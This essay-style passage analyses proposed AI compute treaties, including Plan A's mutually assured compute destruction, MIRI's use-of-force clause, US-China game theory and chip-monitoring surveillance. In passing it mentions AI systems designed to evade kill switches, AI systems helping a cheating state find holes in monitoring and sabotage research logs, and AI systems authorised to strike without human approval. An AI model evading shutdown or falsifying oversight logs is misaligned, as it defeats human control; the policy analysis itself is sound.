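Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building their own kill switches, though researchers do not know whether these would stop a system designed to evade them. A company can use a kill switch on a model it wants to stop, but the switch would not help another government if the company, or the company's own government, wanted to continue.

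### Giving the rival a key

Petrie suggests that several regulators should have to sign each licence, so that someone who stole one key could not forge a licence. If the United States and China both had to sign, either could stop the other's chips. Scher and colleagues mention this arrangement as a way to disable the chips of a state that leaves their treaty, but do not include it in the draft.

The manufacturer's key would then become the weak point, because anyone who has it can sign firmware with the licence check removed. Nvidia is an American company, so Chinese officials would worry that Washington could order it to release such firmware for American chips, and American officials would have the same worry about Huawei. The two governments would probably also have to approve each firmware version together.

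Plan A gives each power this kind of control over the other's new data centres. American chips would stop working if they stopped receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would depend in the same way on messages from the United States.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo acknowledges that officials may suspect a hidden way around the electronic lock. Plan A therefore adds what he calls a "very blunt, dumb approach" that would be harder to fool. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. The unofficial *Executive summary* of Plan A quotes the scenario's reasoning that, if the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips before they arrived. The same would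 happen in reverse in Mongolia.

The "continue" messages are the only non-military part of mutually assured compute destruction. The rest relies on troops entering a third country, or at least on the expectation that they will. Kokotajlo hopes this would be fairly bloodless, since nobody would have to fire missiles at data centres outside Washington, but he admits that it could still lead to a world war.

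The hosts might also refuse. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes Kyle Corbitt, who cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the reason is that the United States could easily attack Canada. Kokotajlo replies that the United States and China could choose other hosts, and that many countries would want the money and influence. A host could also seize or destroy the data centres itself, so both powers would have to trust it not to.

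### What happens if the deal fails

Plan A needs a drastic remedy because it lets the world keep building chips while limiting what developers may do with them. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares the growing stock of chips to fuel piling up beside a fire. Total compute would increase about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the plan broke down in 2033, an intelligence explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster (5 × 5), and if it broke down in 2040, about 600 times faster. A process that would have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

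A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that extra chips cannot speed up everything. If researchers have to wait a week for an experiment's result, more compute does not shorten the wait. If such waiting made up a tenth of the original year and the rest went 25 times faster, the process would take about 50 days instead of 15. That would give the other governments more time, but still far less than sanctions take.

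Davidson sees three problems with relying on compute destruction. The first is that a rival has to detect the breach almost immediately. If that takes several days, the cheat might already have a superintelligence, or might have copied its model and methods to another site. Millions of AI systems could also help the cheat search for holes in the monitoring. Kokotajlo replies that anyone could read the research logs as they appeared, so outsiders would notice dangerous work about as fast as possible. But this depends on the logs being accurate, and Davidson expects a cheat to sabotage them first.

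The second problem is disabling the compute in time. A power that cheats might have secretly broken the electronic lock, or have troops ready to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests that neither power should be allowed armed forces near its own data centres. Involving more than two powers would complicate enforcement. If European countries caught up and placed some of their data centres within China's reach and others within America's, neither China nor America could stop Europe by itself.

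The third problem, which worries Davidson most, is whether anyone would go through with the destruction. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps the peace because it stops each side from attacking. In Plan A, the same fear would discourage the victim from destroying the cheat's data centres, so the cheat could continue. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding, and by then those factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy.

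The victim's choice depends on how much it would lose. Suppose a government values avoiding domination by a rival's superintelligence at $100 trillion, and expects compute destruction to prevent that. If the destruction would cost the government $5 trillion, it should go ahead if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 5%. If its data centres, factories and robots grow in value until the destruction would cost $50 trillion, the chance has to be above 50%. So as AI becomes more useful, the threat becomes less credible and a breakdown becomes more dangerous.

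China would have a further reason to hesitate before punishing an American violation. Each power would keep some chips in storage in proportion to what it owned before the deal, and the other could not destroy them. Davidson notes that in Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. If only the stored chips survived, the split would be 80% to 8%. China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

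Davidson tentatively suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but no leader could then stop an attack triggered by a faulty sensor. That would be dangerous because many alarms are likely to be false.

Kokotajlo accepts that a government might go ahead because it doubts the others will carry out their threat. In his example, a new American president thinks companies have found a safe path to superintelligence, and the United States proceeds. Other countries are worried, but not enough to wreck their economies. He still thinks this would be better than the present course, because the world would have had several years to study the risks and question the safety claims. That may be right, but it supports the delay and the openness without showing that the threat of destruction would work.

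Davidson would instead limit the build-up of compute by banning new chips and chip factories first and letting software improve slowly. If the deal broke down, everyone would still need years to build more data centres. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that extra compute lets developers use safer methods that are less efficient. According to the *Executive summary*, Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, thinks building more data centres is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious concern and both verification and compute destruction are reliable. Davidson's objections cast serious doubt on whether compute destruction would be reliable.

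### False alarms and blackmail

Friedman argues that vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse. Nuclear submarines can survive an attack and retaliate, so their owners can wait. The owner of a data centre in Mongolia might start a forbidden training run because it feared losing the chips in an attack. Its rival might strike first out of a similar fear. Friedman cites the plan's estimate of about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6% a year, so the two powers could not treat such a crisis as remote.

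Either power might also use its control over the other's chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The online critic who faulted the AI Futures Project for its missing dispute procedure imagines a case in which China's economy depends less on AI chips than America's, so China could destroy both sides' compute and come out ahead. Chinese leaders might also fear an unstable American president. The critic's scenario for China is almost the reverse of Davidson's worry that China would lose too much to act. Which is right depends on whether China cares more about its share of the remaining compute or the damage to its economy.

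Kokotajlo replies that the heavy losses are deliberate. He does not want governments to threaten each other's data centres over a tariff, and expects them to accept such losses only to prevent something they fear more. But the losses make both blackmail and punishment less believable, so raising or lowering them cannot solve both problems.

Electronic locks partly solve this problem because a government can use them in small, reversible steps. It could withhold permission from one suspected data centre for a day, pending an inspection, and the chips would work again once new licences arrived. A government is much more likely to carry out a threat of this size, and a false alarm would interrupt a day's work instead of wrecking an economy. The other side could retaliate just as mildly. Governments would also be tempted to use small cut-offs in trade disputes, so the treaty should list the grounds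 for them and require any government that imposes one to request an inspection at the same time.

### Force in the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft has no remote shut-off, but Article XII explicitly authorises force. A member may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is developing superintelligence or about to try. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, milder penalties or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first.

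The article is also meant to limit attacks. The attacker should minimise harm to civilians and may not use the attack to take territory, overthrow a government or extract resources. As soon as security permits, the attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, the other side has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips, or the attacker itself decides that the threat is over.

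Other members agree not to treat an attack that meets these rules as aggression, and not to retaliate. China would be promising in advance to accept an American strike on a Chinese data centre, and the United States would be promising China the same. It is hard to imagine either keeping that promise, and a state outside the treaty would not have made it.

The draft bases its authority on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and extends that right to pre-emptive action, but Article 51 refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Israel called its raid on Osirak self-defence, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

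Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they could have left the threat of force implicit, as similar agreements often do. They spelled it out because they think clear consequences deter better and written limits make abuse less likely. They also think the threat is necessary because some governments may wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them and so would not be deterred by the danger of the technology itself.

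### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that rivals would sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not a treaty allowed it. A state that feared being dominated by another's superintelligence would try to stop the project, perhaps first by hacking it and eventually by attacking its data centres. Each side would know this and hold back. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and Mowshowitz describes Plan A's compute destruction as a version of it.

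They think this form of deterrence could be stable but needs care. They recommend that states tell each other clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside. Letting rivals see inside is a form of verification, so even deterrence by sabotage would benefit from some of the mechanisms a treaty would use.

Sabotage would mostly delay a country's AI development. Chip sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year. If a country's compute grows at that rate, destroying 90% of it would set the country back about two and a half years, since 2.5 to the power of 2.5 is roughly ten. The government could shorten the delay by giving all its surviving chips to one project, and its researchers would keep their knowledge. Attacking chip factories would cause a longer delay, but the most important ones are in Taiwan, and an attack there could start the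 war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

Cyber sabotage is less likely than bombing to start a war, but it may not achieve much more. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. The 2025 bombing left inspectors unable to account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. If a state were determined to resume its work, its rivals would have to attack repeatedly, and each attack would give it more reason to hide its next project.

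### Can a treaty do without force?

Sanctions alone have seldom achieved major goals, which supports the view that force is necessary. But in most of the recorded cases, sanctions began after a government had already chosen to defy those imposing them, and Miller's findings suggest that economic threats work better before a government makes that choice.

Several agreements have also lasted without a clause like Article XII. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases and lets members inspect each other's stations, but does not authorise attacks on violators. The Montreal Protocol has no such clause either. But cheating on these agreements offered far less of an advantage than some governments expect from superintelligence.

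The START treaties are a closer comparison, since the two sides were rivals and the stakes were high. Neither treaty authorised a strike on a violator, but both sides had thousands of nuclear weapons, and each could answer cheating by building more. Under a compute treaty, the equivalent response would be to resume training. That threat requires no military force and is easy to believe, but carrying it out would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop.

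For most countries, control of the chip supply could replace much of the force that Article XII relies on. In Yudkowsky's example, North Korea runs stolen chips at an unmonitored site. If those chips needed weekly licences, they would stop working within days of the theft, and nobody would have to find or bomb the building. This would not work on older chips without locks. But if manufacturers put locks in every new chip, locked chips would provide most of the world's AI compute within two years at the recent rate of sales growth. A coalition could buy back or closely guard many of the unlocked chips.

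The United States and China could get around such controls more easily, because each has its own chip designers and the resources to break locks. If either decided to race, the other could withhold licences, cut trade, resume its own training or attack. Attacking a nuclear power would be the least credible and most dangerous of these responses. Both governments could attack regardless of the treaty, and each would take that into account. Article XII would therefore add little deterrence between them, but it would give smaller countries a reason not to sign, because it permits strikes on their territory. Negotiators could drop the authorisation to attack and the promise not to retaliate, and keep the limits on civilian harm, territorial gains and the length of any attack.

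## Getting the United States, China and other states to join and stay

The United States and China could make staying outside a compute treaty very damaging for most countries, but no coalition could force those two to comply without ruinous sanctions or the risk of war. Economic leverage will also weaken, because American threats to cut off chips will matter less as China catches up. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said Chinese buyers have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they may buy under licence because China is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. The two powers will therefore keep a treaty only while each prefers it to a race and can check that the other is complying.

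### When a country would race, halt or cheat

Suppose each country can either halt or race. The scores below are invented. A joint halt counts as 0, building superintelligence first as 10, and living under a rival's superintelligence as −10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and each loses 2 points to the effort. Superintelligence has some chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it, and that outcome counts as −100.

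| This country | The other country | Score if there is no chance of catastrophe | Score at a 5% chance | Score at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Halts | 10 | 4.5 | −12 |
| Halts | Races | −10 | −14.5 | −28 |
| Races | Races | −2 | −6.9 | −21.6 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 0% or 5%, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a joint halt to a race. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a country that trusts the other to halt has no reason to cheat, because cheating would risk its own destruction. It would still race if it expected the other to, because a country that halted alone would still face the danger and would also lose the race. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt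 when p, the chance of catastrophe, reaches about 9%, where 10 × (1 − p) = 100 × p.

In a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors have to catch cheats. If getting caught stops the project and brings a penalty of 5, a leader who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe will comply once the chance of getting caught is above 47%, while one who sees no danger will comply only above 67%. In a stag hunt, inspectors mostly have to show each side that the other has stopped, because a false rumour could restart the race.

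A country's willingness to halt depends on how likely it thinks it is to win, as well as on how much it fears catastrophe. A country that gives itself an 80% chance of winning would expect to score 4 in a race with no catastrophe, so it would rather race openly than halt unless it put the chance of catastrophe above about 4%. Both countries can be that confident at once, the United States because it has most of the chips and China because its laboratories have stayed close with far fewer. A country that gives itself only a 20% chance would want a joint halt even if it saw no danger of catastrophe, because it expects to lose.

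Martin and Kelly's claim that restraint is the rational choice for each country therefore depends on what its leaders believe, and leaders are replaced. If a U.S. president who puts the danger at 20% is followed by one who puts it at 5%, the new president could gain by cheating, even if nothing has changed in China. Inspections would have to be strict enough to deter the least worried leader either country is likely to have.

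### What the two governments say they want

Chinese officials favour cooperation on AI safety in general terms. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the Chinese government's website, reports that Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) says long-term prospects for AI cooperation "remain promising". It credits the Beijing summit in May with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue".

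Xi did not propose a cap on training, and on the same day he urged Asian and Pacific leaders to use AI more widely to promote growth. China may want safety talks but not a halt. According to *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, Beijing's aims in May were to extend a trade truce, gain time and avoid new tariffs and export controls. A treaty could meet some of these aims by replacing one-sided American controls with limits that bind both countries.

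President Trump sounds less interested. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him in Shenzhen calling AI "almost completely good" but with "bad elements" that need careful management. In the same speech he opposed "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish news agency Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". The difference matters because a president who objects only to global rules might still accept a deal between two countries.

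*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supporting dialogue that does not "drift toward global governance". An international technical body with inspectors in American data centres would be hard to reconcile with that position. Bessent also says American laboratories must keep their lead because that is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

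Investors would add to the pressure. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, people began to wonder whether developers would need so many chips, and Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day. A treaty that stopped large training runs would give shareholders a much stronger reason to sell. Most of the companies that would lose value are American, so most of the lobbying would take place in Washington.

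### Would China sign and cheat?

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that China wants AI arms control partly because it is behind in AI models and hardware and would gain if everyone slowed down. Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. In their view, American companies would obey a treaty because American courts enforce the law, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China would then learn about the restricted technology while the United States fell behind.

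One article argues that inspection is almost useless for AI, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. (The article credits Claude, Anthropic's model, with writing most of the part that includes this argument.) That is a good objection to a treaty on how people use AI. A compute limit depends on how many chips exist and whether they are being used for training, which inspectors have a better chance of checking.

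Dodge and Hochberg's alternative relies on many of the same controls. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise, and they concede that buyers already get around the rules. If governments could trace chips well enough to keep them from China against its will, they could probably trace them better with its help. Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that the West's hold on these bottlenecks has a "half-life" of only five to ten years, which is a reason to negotiate while the United States still has something to trade.

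The objection about the two countries' legal systems is harder to answer. An American engineer who discovered a secret training run could go to a court, a newspaper or Congress, while a Chinese engineer would take a far greater risk by doing the same. Whistleblowers would therefore protect China from American cheating better than they would protect the United States from Chinese cheating. American negotiators would have to make up the difference by negotiating for more inspectors and stricter chip counts.

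The article's main historical example, Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, is less convincing. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that other governments knew of the violations but lacked the will to respond. The winners of the First World War had also forced the treaty on Germany.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a warning about unequal limits. It allowed Japan three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan signed, came to resent the ratio, and in 1934 gave notice that it would leave. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If a treaty froze that ratio, China would have to accept far worse terms than Japan did, but if it let China catch up, the United States would have to give up its lead.

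An equal cap on training would avoid some of this dispute, since the United States could keep its extra chips to serve customers. But those chips would also let it break out of the agreement faster, so Chinese officials would still see them as a threat. They might ask the United States to put some of the chips in storage, or in a country where China could reach them.

### Taiwan, the other suppliers and the hosts

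A treaty would need inspectors inside TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but China claims Taiwan and would object to Taiwan signing as a state. Diplomats have found ways around this before. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency. Taiwan also belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory". It could probably accept international inspectors on similar terms, but it would be less willing to let Chinese officials into its most valuable factories.

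Taiwan would also worry that Washington might trade away its interests. In the Shenzhen meeting where Xi raised AI, he also pressed Trump over Taiwan, and according to Xinhua, Trump said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Many people in Taiwan think the world's need for Taiwanese chips helps deter a Chinese invasion, and a treaty that reduced demand for AI chips would weaken that protection.

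The Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines, and Japan makes others, along with most of the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. In 2023, after months of American lobbying, both governments restricted exports of advanced equipment, mainly to keep it from China. Chinese chipmakers bought heavily before the rules took effect, which suggests that a treaty's export rules should start on the day governments announce them. Joining a treaty that China had also signed would be easier in one respect than imposing those restrictions, because neither country would have to fear Chinese retaliation. But their companies could lose sales everywhere, not just in China.

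South Korea's position is similar. Samsung and SK Hynix, its two makers of high-bandwidth memory, also run large factories in China, so a dispute between the United States and China could hurt them more than a joint limit would. All these governments would probably want a say in how the treaty works. They could have ordinary votes on matters such as factory inspections and compensation, but no veto on the council.

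Countries that host large data centres have less bargaining power over the hardware than its suppliers do. In November the United States moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Chip suppliers can attach conditions like these to every sale, including a duty to admit inspectors. But inspectors still need the host's permission to enter, and a host that broke its promise would already have the chips.

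Poorer countries might see a treaty as a way for the countries leading in AI to stay ahead. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed regional pools of chips. Such pools would meet part of that demand, but a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent poorer countries from building large models of their own.

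### Where diplomacy stands

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September the two governments held their first AI dialogue while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, they agreed to hold regular talks on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to open a channel for reporting incidents, a term the White House did not define. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

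After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. China's published account includes Xi's general remark about human control but no such agreement. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

At the close of the Barbados summit on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to create within a year a framework for managing AI risks. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that countries also need common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

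Two weeks earlier, France had persuaded five other countries, including Canada, and ten companies to join it in signing the Paris Call. The signatories call the risks of the most advanced models "inherently global" (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms, but that CeSIA, a French safety group, says the document lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

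In late July, more than 1,000 staff at AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development.

| Initiative | Verification | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | None announced | None announced |
| Shenzhen talks | None announced | None announced |
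| Guterres's proposed framework | Independent oversight, which states have yet to design | None announced |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No common limit to enforce |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Asks governments to develop the tools | None proposed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None inside other countries | Up to twenty years in prison |

The only initiative with serious penalties is a bill that Congress has not passed, and an American law cannot require China to admit inspectors to its data centres. The incident channel may prove more useful than it looks, because if the two governments later agree on a limit, they could use the channel to make and answer accusations, and officials on both sides would already know each other.

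### Starting at home

In Plan A's story, the United States and China reach a deal before either imposes serious domestic rules. A month after publishing it, members of the AI Futures Project suggested that the reverse order might be better. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the American government could slow its companies down today with almost no preparation. They expect this to slow Chinese companies too, because those companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new methods to steal.

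The simplest proposed rule is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, for instance by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. A looser version would reserve perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%, so they would have little reason to use it to develop a secret advantage, and auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research.

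A different rule would let companies automate their research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Eventually, independent assessors might keep each company's risk below a set limit. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity or its future), which would still allow each company a chance of about 11% a year.

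Scher and colleagues also favour a staged route that begins with transparency. Audited disclosures would show whether outsiders can account for a company's compute, but not whether a government would tell the truth about its own compute. A domestic limit would show that a government will accept the disadvantages of a limit, and that auditors can catch a company that doesn't want to comply. Another country would learn little from either step unless its own experts could check the results.

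The two governments could therefore exchange inspectors at a few data centres with little to keep secret, and run exercises in which one side hides some chips or a training run for the other to find. They would learn how often inspectors succeed against a real state, which nobody knows now. They could then try a joint cap for a year or two, perhaps starting around 10²⁷ FLOP and lowering it as inspectors showed that they could enforce a stricter limit.

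Each stage must require participants to give up something they planned to do. If the first cap were above the amount of compute anyone planned to use, everyone would comply, and nobody would learn how the United States or China behaves when it could gain by cheating. A cap slightly below what companies planned to use would be a much better test, and the damage would be small if it failed.

Going first is also risky, because a Chinese company might catch up within months if the United States paused alone. A partial slowdown would leave more time, particularly if Chinese progress slowed as well, but probably not years. The United States could give its domestic limit an end date and offer to extend it if China adopted the same limit and let American inspectors check compliance.

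## Would enforcement create a surveillance state?

Inspections strict enough to catch a great power cheating could also give governments new ways to watch ordinary people. Critics of Plan A consider this one of its worst effects, while its defenders think chip rules would be routine industrial regulation. Often the critics are discussing access to what people do with chips, while the defenders are discussing rules about who owns them.

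### The charge

The online critic who faulted Plan A for lacking a dispute procedure also makes the most detailed case against its monitoring. Nearly all AI chips would sit in data centres where network taps copy the traffic in readable form. The plan's designers also expect almost the whole economy to run on AI. People would use it to manage companies, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government that could read AI traffic could read nearly everything. The critic compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer.

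Plan A promises privacy to some users, but the critic points out that nothing enforces the promise. The United States can destroy China's data centres if China breaks the training limit, but neither government has much reason to object if the other starts reading its own citizens' conversations. Another participant in the discussion argued that every plan for spreading power has a close variant that leaves the power with whoever carries it out, and that governments would choose that variant.

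In an earlier essay, a specialist in AI workloads who advised the American government on chip export controls attacks the comparison with nuclear inspection. Inspectors can follow uranium to a power station and ignore what people do with the electricity, but the specialist argues that AI chips are more like the electricity because they have countless legitimate uses. The specialist spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses without invading everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The specialist accepts some export controls and customer checks, but fears that whoever ran a much stricter system could use it to hold power permanently, especially while democracy is weakening.

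The objection is weaker against a limit on training, because inspectors using the hash checks described in *A system overview* would not need to read what people ask AI models. But Plan A also aims to stop people from using permitted models for forbidden AI research, which means examining conversations. In a reply quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the plan's designers argue that monitoring would keep a secret project from using the best legal models for its research. They also expect such a project to have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal.

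### The defence

Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, recalls a story about a Washington insider who was tired of technology people. Whenever the insider suggested an obvious rule, the technology people said only a world dictatorship could enforce it, although officials had regulated eggs or milk the same way for fifty years.

Alexander mainly compares enforcement to the regulation of controlled drugs such as Xanax, an anxiety medication. Factories that make Xanax and pharmacies that buy it must register and admit inspectors. Plan A would impose similar duties on chip factories, the companies that buy chips and the data centres that house them. Buyers would also need permission to resell. Alexander sees no sign that drug controls have led to dictatorship. They annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's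 supply of Xanax still costs about $14.

He accepts that enforcement can do more damage than the rule itself. The American ban on cocaine led to police raids and street searches, and enriched foreign cartels. He expects far less of this with chips, because chipmaking has fewer factories than the drug industry, and they belong to bigger companies. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing power already falls by about 30% a year. Chipmaking would go from about as annoying as the average American industry to more annoying than 95% of American industries.

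MIRI's researchers similarly argue that because AI chips are expensive and specialised, tracking them should have few side effects. They also think an unregulated race is more likely to end in tyranny. Alexander agrees about the race. He expects that by default one company would win and then merge with its government, fall under its control or overthrow it. Under Plan A, he expects ten to fifteen companies in three to five countries to have roughly equal AI.

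The comparison with Xanax supports chip tracking better than it supports the rest of Plan A. American pharmacies record sales of controlled drugs in a database that doctors across the state can read, so drug control involves monitoring patients as well as factories. Chip tracking would not monitor people who use AI models, but Plan A's network taps could, and Alexander leaves the taps out of his list of ways the plan would reduce freedom.

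### Who would be watched

| Who | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | International inspectors record the chips they produce | Both governments inspect factories and trace chips |
| Data centres | Inspectors count chips and check the work, if possible through hashes and yes-or-no results | Each government's equipment can read traffic in the other's data centres |
| AI researchers | National agencies and foreign officials can interview them and track their jobs | Anyone can read most of their code and results |
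| AI users | Inspectors need not see conversations | Governments could read many conversations, and companies would have to store most of them |
| Owners of home computers | Nobody, below sixteen H100-equivalents | Nobody at first, with taxes or redesigned chips possible later |

In the first two rows, both designs focus on a small number of firms, which fits Alexander's account of ordinary regulation. The designs differ most in how they treat AI users. Under Plan A, an American's conversation with a chatbot could pass through a device chosen by China, and a Chinese user's through one chosen by the United States. Each government would have to trust that the other's device reported only what the deal allowed.

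A stricter halt might not be less intrusive. The AI Futures Project's alternative, Plan S, would ban AI research in all major nations, and the project hopes researchers would come to see the work as taboo, as biologists do human cloning. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly sympathetic review, doubts that a taboo could slow progress tenfold. It expects a slowdown that large to require "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance", partly because the line between allowed and forbidden research would be less clear than it is for cloning. MIRI's draft also includes a research ban, so it could spare AI users but put more pressure on scientists.

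### What governments can already see

Alexander also argues that people already accept much worse surveillance. His bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich, and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. He says that in January 2026 the Trump administration quietly adopted chip rules that go beyond Plan A in some respects, as part of a scheme to sell certain chips to China. Sellers must identify their customers, confirm that those customers identify theirs, and vouch for the physical security of the places where the chips will be used. An outside laboratory must test the chips' performance.

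AI companies read some conversations too. Alexander cites a case in which about a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly debated whether to tell the police about a user who had described gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, and months later the user killed eight people in Canada.

In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project argues that network taps would spread power rather than concentrate it. Séb Krier, a critic of the plan, had objected to the taps. The project replies that the American government can already find out what happens in a data centre, take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, or stop a model's release with export controls. Taps, it argues, would let the public and foreign governments see what the American government can already see.

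However, a direct connection to the hardware would remove an existing legal check. American officials can currently make a company hand over recorded conversations if they have good reason to suspect that these contain evidence of wrongdoing. A participant in the online discussion points out that officials might lie about the reason, but they would have to lie to someone outside the government. Another reader adds that using the government's existing powers takes political capital, and that a court may block them.

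A recent dispute illustrates both sides. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that the American government declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain in February 2026 and banned it from government contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or certain autonomous weapons. The government could punish the company severely, as the AI Futures Project would expect, but the company could still refuse. If the government had its own tap in the data centre, it might not need the company's consent.

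Customer checks for chips look unremarkable next to existing rules, but those rules are a much weaker precedent for readable taps. This is because banks, chatbot companies and telephone networks each see only part of a person's life, while under Plan A one system could monitor most of what people do with AI.

### How much AI use could stay private

Plan A's main protection for AI users is zero data retention, which means the company does not store their questions or the answers. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* divides AI use into three tiers. Models that do AI research would have to run inside specially monitored research data centres. Companies would have to keep logs when models work in other dangerous fields, such as building robots or studying engineered pandemics. Most other uses, including chatbots, medicine and law, could run without stored data, although filters would still check for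 misuse.

However, only models behind the frontier would qualify for true zero retention, so a patient or lawyer who wanted complete privacy would have to use a weaker model. Guards would also carry all the logs from the dangerous fields, and some from ordinary use, to the research data centres so that safety researchers could study them.

The plan also caps the computing capacity that can run under each rule. The critic gives these worldwide figures:

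| Rule on stored data | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of the three caps combined |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| Probabilistic zero retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
| Retention allowed throughout | 100 billion | 99.9% |

These shares overstate the problem in the early years. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, so the middle cap alone could have covered all of them. But in Plan A's scenario, the United States is allowed 5 billion by 2032, according to figures quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, and the worldwide cap of 100 million would be only 2% of that.

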